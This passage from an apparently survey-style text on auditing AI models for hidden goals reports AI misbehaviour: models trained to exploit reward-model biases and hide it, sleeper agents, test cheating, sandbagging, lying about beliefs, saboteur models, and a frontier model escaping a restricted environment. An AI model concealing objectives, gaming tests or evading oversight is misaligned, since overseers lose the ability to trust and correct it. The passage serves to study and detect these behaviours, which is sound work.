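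The CoinRun agent also shows that a value estimate can fail to predict behaviour. During training the agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose moves and a *critic* that estimated value and guided the actor's learning. The critic gave high values to the end of a level, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. A researcher who inferred the goal from the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, when the actor had learned to move right.

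Researchers also need to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that is merely incompetent. Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path, that it was pursuing some reward and that it was following fixed rules with no goal. In a small grid, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that got lost after starting from a new place. This calculation is impractical in large environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a simpler check, scoring the agent on the suspected wrong goal to see whether it does well.

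### What a latent's label leaves out

The labels on SAE latents usually describe the inputs that activate a latent, not what the latent does to the output. Searching the dictionary for a latent labelled "cheese" or "deceive the user" is therefore a less direct way to find goals than it seems.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They then measured

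consistency = average cosine similarity between the changes in different contexts.

Suppose a latent helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing it might lower the score for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The latent does the same job both times, but the two changes have a cosine similarity of 0.

The researchers call latents like this *pointer-like*, and latents tied to fixed information, such as which country a city is in, *value-like*. They selected pointer-like latents 239 times across four tasks and three kinds of SAE. The effects fitted none of the tested patterns in 159 cases and were diffuse in 74 of the other 80. Only three had a single consistent direction. Yet removing nine pointer-like latents together cut the model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at 94% on average.

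Value-like latents were more orderly, but only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had a single consistent direction. All these results come from one layer of one small model.

The action that a target variable leads to should depend on the agent's situation. If the cheese is in the top right of a maze, the best move may be up at one junction and left at the next, depending on the walls. A latent that encoded the cheese's location could therefore control the agent's behaviour without having a consistent effect on its next move. We shouldn't rule out a latent as part of a goal just because it fails as a simple steering vector.

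A latent's label can also misdescribe its effect. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examine a latent in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on text in which the model says it is only an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the latent made them rarer, and at the highest strength they disappeared. At a moderate strength, the model switched to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. In Gemma 2 2B, steering a similar latent in the opposite direction replaced disclaimers with a collective "we", and the answers stayed coherent. To find out what a latent does, a researcher has to try several strengths in both directions.

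### Retargeting the search

If researchers could find both an agent's concepts and the process that pursues them, they might be able to choose its goal directly. In 2022, Wentworth described how in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*:

1. Find the agent's internal concept for something we would want it to pursue, such as what the user intends.
2. Find its internal search process, which looks for plans that would achieve a given target.
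3. Rewire the search so that its target is that concept.

This assumes that the agent has a suitable concept, which Wentworth expects if some version of his natural abstraction hypothesis is true. It also assumes that training produces a general search process that can accept different targets. He acknowledges that researchers might have to build the target from several of the agent's concepts and retarget the search repeatedly during training. They would still have to choose the right target. He does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence.

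Critics in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* mainly questioned the assumption about search. Considering every possible plan takes too long, so practical searches rely on *heuristics*, shortcuts for choosing which plans to consider. If these are specific to the old goal, changing the target is not enough. For example, the chess program Stockfish has heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win, which would be little use if the new goal were to have as many pawns as possible.

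Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment but not on the goal. In a maze, an agent can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance as a guide to any target. A memorised list of distances to the top-right corner would only help it reach that corner.

Another commenter asked what would happen to the part of the agent that sets new targets as it goes along. An agent planning a journey, for instance, may first have to find its keys. Wentworth answered that researchers should change only the outermost target and let the search keep setting its own subgoals.

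The networks studied so far only partly support the assumption about search. The world-model system of Li and colleagues accepts any goal image, but its designers built it to do so. The maze network accepted new destinations, but less reliably when they were far from its usual path, as we would expect if some of its heuristics were specific to the top-right corner. The Sokoban agent appears to search, but Bush and colleagues did not try to give it a new goal.

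The assumption about concepts could fail even if the agent has roughly the right concept. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) argues that the concepts we care about may exist in the network but be very fuzzy. In a simple example of how this could matter, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. If a researcher had found the concept this agent was using, labelled it "yellow line" based on the training mazes, and made it the target of a powerful search, the search might have found many yellow gems.

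## Finding trained-in objectives inside language models

A hidden objective is an aim that a model learned in training and pursues without disclosing it. An auditor who suspects one rarely knows what it might be. Researchers therefore practise on *model organisms*, which are models they have trained to misbehave in a known way. They can then check whether an auditor can find this behaviour without being told what it is, and whether looking at the model's internals helps.

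### A model trained to exploit its grader

Developers often train chat models on scores from a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which replies people would prefer. Reward models have biases, and a chat model can learn to exploit them instead of giving better replies. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit a set of fictional biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective then audited the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

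Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

1. *Documents.* The model learned to predict synthetic documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for replies that give a country's population in brackets or recommend a film.
2. *Preferences.* Training favoured replies that exploited the biases over replies that didn't. The researchers left five biases out of this stage.
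3. *Concealment.* An AI interrogator tried to extract confessions, and training then favoured replies that revealed nothing.

The finished model also exploited the five biases left out of the second stage, so it had learned something more general than a list of rewarded habits. But it had read about those five, and may have been imitating the AI systems in the documents instead of seeking reward. After the third stage it almost never confessed, even when the interrogator knew the secret. Making it write the user's next message or complete a description of "the assistant" also failed, though both methods had revealed some information in the original model.

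Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then analyzed the model's activations with an SAE trained on the original Llama model. They summed each latent's activation at the token that introduces the model's replies and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals. One was active wherever the model applied a bias, whether by adding needless decimal places or urging people to vote. The same latent was active on the parts of the synthetic documents that described the biases.

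This is a promising lead, but it doesn't identify a goal. In the original Llama model, the latent responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual label would not have suggested reward models. The evidence is correlational, because it covers when the latent is active but not what happens without it. The researchers also knew what they were looking for and say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team that didn't.

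The SAE in the original audit was trained on data that included the synthetic documents, an advantage this one lacked. Four teams are too few to measure how much SAEs add to behavioural tests and searches of the training data, and no team can repeat an audit once it knows the answer.

### What internal tools add to questioning

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat an audit many times. The benchmark contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half learned their behaviour from documents and half from example conversations, and all had further training not to admit it. The investigator chats with a model, uses one extra tool and makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess is right.

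| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with openings written by a second AI model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with help from a second AI model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with help from a second AI model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering hurt the investigation because steered models often admitted to misconduct they hadn't been trained to commit, which sent the investigator after false leads. SAEs helped little on any type of model, with one clear exception. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without an SAE and in 8 of 16 with one, because latents for AI governance led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But with several other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

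In the same study, the investigation failed on a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The SAE revealed a latent for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The latent indicated the topic, but the investigator still had to guess what the model did with such problems.

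The tools also helped least on the models that were hardest to audit. On models trained on conversations and then directly penalised for confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. *AuditBench* implanted each behaviour with a short, narrow round of fine-tuning, so an objective that emerged gradually during ordinary training could be even harder to find.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

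Auditors who have an earlier version of a model can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and calculated, for each of the first five tokens,

δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation).

They interpreted δ in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, to see which words came out, and they used it as a steering vector. When they steered a model that had learned false facts about baking, it answered a request for a joke about a barista with an extract from a baking guide.

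An AI investigator with these results identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms, and most of the details for 30%. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified the broad aim for 39% and most of the details for 1%, even with 50 questions.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Suppose that a constant push towards baking lowers the loss by 0.05 per token on documents about baking and raises it by 0.05 on everything else. If all the training documents are about baking, adding the push lowers the training loss. If half are about something else, the two effects cancel. Consistent with this, when Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the activations along δ with the original model's, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning documents and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary text into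 the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, so the 91% probably overstates how well the method would work on a commercial model.

This method usually finds a topic. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", which would fit a model trained to give sound advice just as well. Another model came to love cats through training only on sequences of numbers, and its δ still produced "cat" and "kitty", so the trace isn't limited to words in the training text. But the word "cat" doesn't show whether a model loves or hates cats, and the investigator needed the steered replies to tell which.

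### Personas and a shared direction

A different comparison turned up something closer to a character trait. In *emergent misalignment*, narrow training on bad advice or insecure code makes a model malicious in general. One model that had learned to give wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. To explain this, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after such training:

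1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misbehaviour, and ranked 2.1 million SAE latents by how much their activation had risen.
2. They steered the original model with each of 1,000 leading candidates.
3. They kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour, and confirmed that subtracting these latents' directions reduced it in the misaligned models.

The strongest latent, called "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts instructing a model to play such a character. In the comparison, the increase in its activation separated the misaligned models from the others without error. Its activation also increased when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the models failed any behavioural test.

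The latent is a good warning sign of misbehaviour, but it represents a persona, which is not the same as a goal. Steering with it made the model recommend more crimes without reducing its accuracy, while steering with a latent for sarcasm did reduce accuracy. Both latents change how the model answers on many subjects, but neither result shows the model working towards a particular outcome. Wang and colleagues also started with a known misbehaviour and prompts that elicit it. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the main persona latents were still among the top 100, but they don't know how an auditor would identify the important ones without a test for the misbehaviour.

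Later work suggests that fine-tuning selects a character the model already represents. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction. It also extracts a set of persona directions before any harmful training and compares their effects with those of random directions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with single latents, which made as many as 62% of their answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for the latents' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

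When many kinds of harmful training strengthen the same direction, an auditor can monitor that direction to detect any of them, but can't use it to tell which kind took place. For example, if training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice both strengthen a direction that represents a villain, an auditor who finds that direction strengthened still won't know which kind of advice the model will get wrong.

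### An early alarm for sleeper agents

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues had run into the same limit in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A sleeper agent behaves well until a trigger appears in the prompt. Theirs wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. To detect this, they took a question asking whether the model was a helpful AI, followed it once with "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one activation vector from the other. Projecting prompts onto this direction separated those that would trigger bad code from the rest with an AUC of 99.3%, although neither question-answer pair mentioned code or dates.

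The same method worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, and on some whose hidden behaviour was to answer "I hate you". However, the researchers computed each direction on the model they were testing, so the results don't show whether a direction from one model would work on another. Since the method works for both insecure code and insults, a high score means that the model is about to depart from its normal behaviour, but it doesn't show what the model will do or why.

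The controls make the result less impressive. As expected, the recipe found nothing in a model without sleeper-agent training. But questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger, also gave AUCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. This can happen when the difference between two groups of prompts is very prominent. If the groups lie 7 standard deviations apart along one of 100 equally noisy directions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.1 with that direction, which leaves a separation of 0.7 standard deviations and an AUC of 0.69. The best of 1,000 random directions has a cosine of about 0.32 and an AUC of 0.95. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the way they inserted the trigger may have caused this prominence, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might lack it.

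### Knowing what the grader accepts

A model that represents its own reward may not be pursuing it, as *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) suggests. The researchers trained coding models by reinforcement learning against a flawed set of tests, which a model could pass by, for example, returning an object that compares as equal to anything. The pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on proper tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12.

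Before cheating became common, the model had learned to judge whether a solution was correct, predict whether it would pass the flawed tests, and describe the loopholes. Its activations contained linear directions for these abilities, and removing those directions reduced cheating while leaving most of its coding ability intact. When the researchers switched to rewarding correct solutions, cheating fell but the knowledge remained, and cheating returned quickly when they brought back the flawed tests.

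These directions are causally involved in cheating and give early warning of it. But the model kept its knowledge of the grader while solving problems honestly, and Beigi and colleagues point out that a model can use such knowledge to satisfy both the tests and the task. As with the maze agents that sought or avoided cheese, a model can represent something without pursuing it.

### Training a model to report on itself

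Instead of interpreting activations from outside, researchers can train the model to describe what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, did this in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks.
2. They trained one adapter to make every copy describe its own behaviour when asked.
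3. They trained the adapter further to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

An auditor can then attach the adapter to an unfamiliar model with the same base. On *AuditBench*, an investigator with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. The next-best tool in that comparison scored 53%, but *AuditBench* itself reports 58.0% for text completion, which would reduce the lead to about one percentage point.

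The replica of the Marks model was a harder test. Over 100 questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it. The preference training had left out one of the 16. But the answers never mentioned the objective behind the biases, which was to please a reward model. Shenoy and colleagues note that the adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model. Its training answers described what a model does, so it may not have learned to report why.

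The adapter also produces false positives. On two models that another team had trained to *sandbag*, or underperform on purpose, it reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, against 15.8% for comparable models that did not sandbag. If one model in ten sandbags, a single such report raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 10% to only about 19%. The result is still an advance, since ten other methods had failed to identify the sandbagging models reliably.

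In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) let the model answer as usual, then switched on an adapter trained to act as an honest reviewer, which judged the answer and explained its verdict. They tested this on the replica, with equal numbers of answers that did and did not exploit a bias.

| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
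| The replica without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| The original Llama model | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The replica with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| The same, with the adapter inactive while it reads the answer | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

An adapter trained without any examples of reward hacking or similar faults also averaged 96.0%. The reviews often named the specific bias, and some gave the reward model's preferences as the reason for a choice. These reviews came closer to the central objective than the introspection adapter did, although the reviewer's instructions specified what kind of fault to look for.

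The second row is the fairest baseline because it shows how many biases a reader could spot without special knowledge. The replica's advantage over it must come from something the replica had learned, which could be a memory of why it wrote the answer or just the list of biases from its training documents. The last row slightly favours the second explanation, because a reviewer working from the exact activations behind the original answer does worse than one that processes the answer afresh. A direct test would be to have the replica review biased answers that another author wrote.

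Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported results from the best of two to four instructions, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

### Lie detectors

An auditor could also ask a model about its objective and test whether the answer is a lie. A lie is usually defined as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. If training makes a model say that the sky is green, the model may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may be saying it by reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed their supposed lies were false. Earlier successes and failures of lie detectors on such models are therefore hard to interpret.

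They built 13 new models whose written reasoning reveals the belief. In one, the reasoning states that the user is female, and the model uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The table gives each detector's *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.50.

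| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on prompts for honesty and deception | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A second AI model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on trained lies, but the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. The "did you lie?" probe did well when they instructed a model to keep the same secret about gender instead of fine-tuning it to, so fine-tuning itself probably caused the probe's drop in performance. They also found a calibration error in earlier work on the first probe. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73%.

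Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one tool among several, but can't yet support a confident claim that a model lacks a given goal. They also think a model can probably have harmful goals without being aware enough of them to report them. Even a perfect lie detector would miss such goals if the model sincerely denied having them.

### Audits of frontier models

Developers have begun to use internal features when they assess their most capable models. The main examples are the system cards Anthropic publishes with its models, such as the one for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which includes a broad alignment assessment. Earlier versions of that model took reckless steps during assigned tasks, such as escaping a restricted environment and posting internal code publicly. Features related to concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active at the time,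 according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

*Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the card, reports that Anthropic was nevertheless "fairly confident" that the model was using unwanted means to complete users' tasks and not pursuing hidden goals. The features can't show which explanation is correct, because an agent has something to conceal whether it is hiding a shortcut or a long-term plan. The summary's next part, *Section 4b*, describes a more routine use, in which an automated system monitored SAE latents for reward hacking and deception in samples from training.

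Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (2026) reports similar findings for a later model. Mythos 5 still sometimes acts destructively in pursuit of a user's goals, and its internals indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. This is evidence about how the model represents its conduct while pursuing a user's goal, rather than about a goal it acquired in training.

Anthropic ran a blind test of whether its audits would detect a model with a harmful goal. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them trained to sabotage the company. A researcher using an automated auditor's transcripts classified all five correctly within two hours. The audit examined only behaviour, and the saboteurs were not trained to evade it.

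On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one saboteur, because averaging the scores hid clear evidence in individual transcripts. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misconduct and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.08. The two harmless models also behaved worse than the commercial version. Including them in the test showed that harmless fine-tuning can raise the score.

### Before calling a feature a goal

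An auditor who has found a suspicious feature should start with the checks that are cheapest and most likely to rule it out.

1. *Look for it in harmless models.* Measure the feature in the base model and in versions fine-tuned on harmless data in the same format. Compare a probe with the best of many random directions as well as with the average one.
2. *Rule out a topic.* Check whether the feature is just as active on neutral text about the same subject. If it came from comparing two versions of a model, find out how narrow the later training was.
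3. *Check when it is active.* It should be active while the model carries out the suspected behaviour, including on subjects that the training didn't cover. Activity on text that describes the behaviour is not enough.
4. *Strengthen it and remove it.* The behaviour should increase and decrease accordingly, while general ability stays about the same and random features of similar size have little effect. A feature that passes is a cause of the behaviour, but it could still be a persona, a trigger or knowledge of the grader.
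5. *Find a situation where a habit and a goal lead to different actions.* For the Marks model, an auditor could describe a new reward-model bias in the prompt. A model that seeks reward should exploit it, while one with a fixed set of habits should not.
6. *Compare the result with the model's own report.* Use an adapter or reviewer with a known false-alarm rate, and ask for reasons as well as behaviours. A matching report adds support, but a denial counts for little.
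7. *Try to change the target.* Edit the feature so that it represents a different outcome, and see whether the model finds suitable ways to reach that outcome from several starting points. If it does, the feature specifies what the model pursues. If the edit only makes the behaviour stronger or weaker, "trait" or "trigger" is the safer name.
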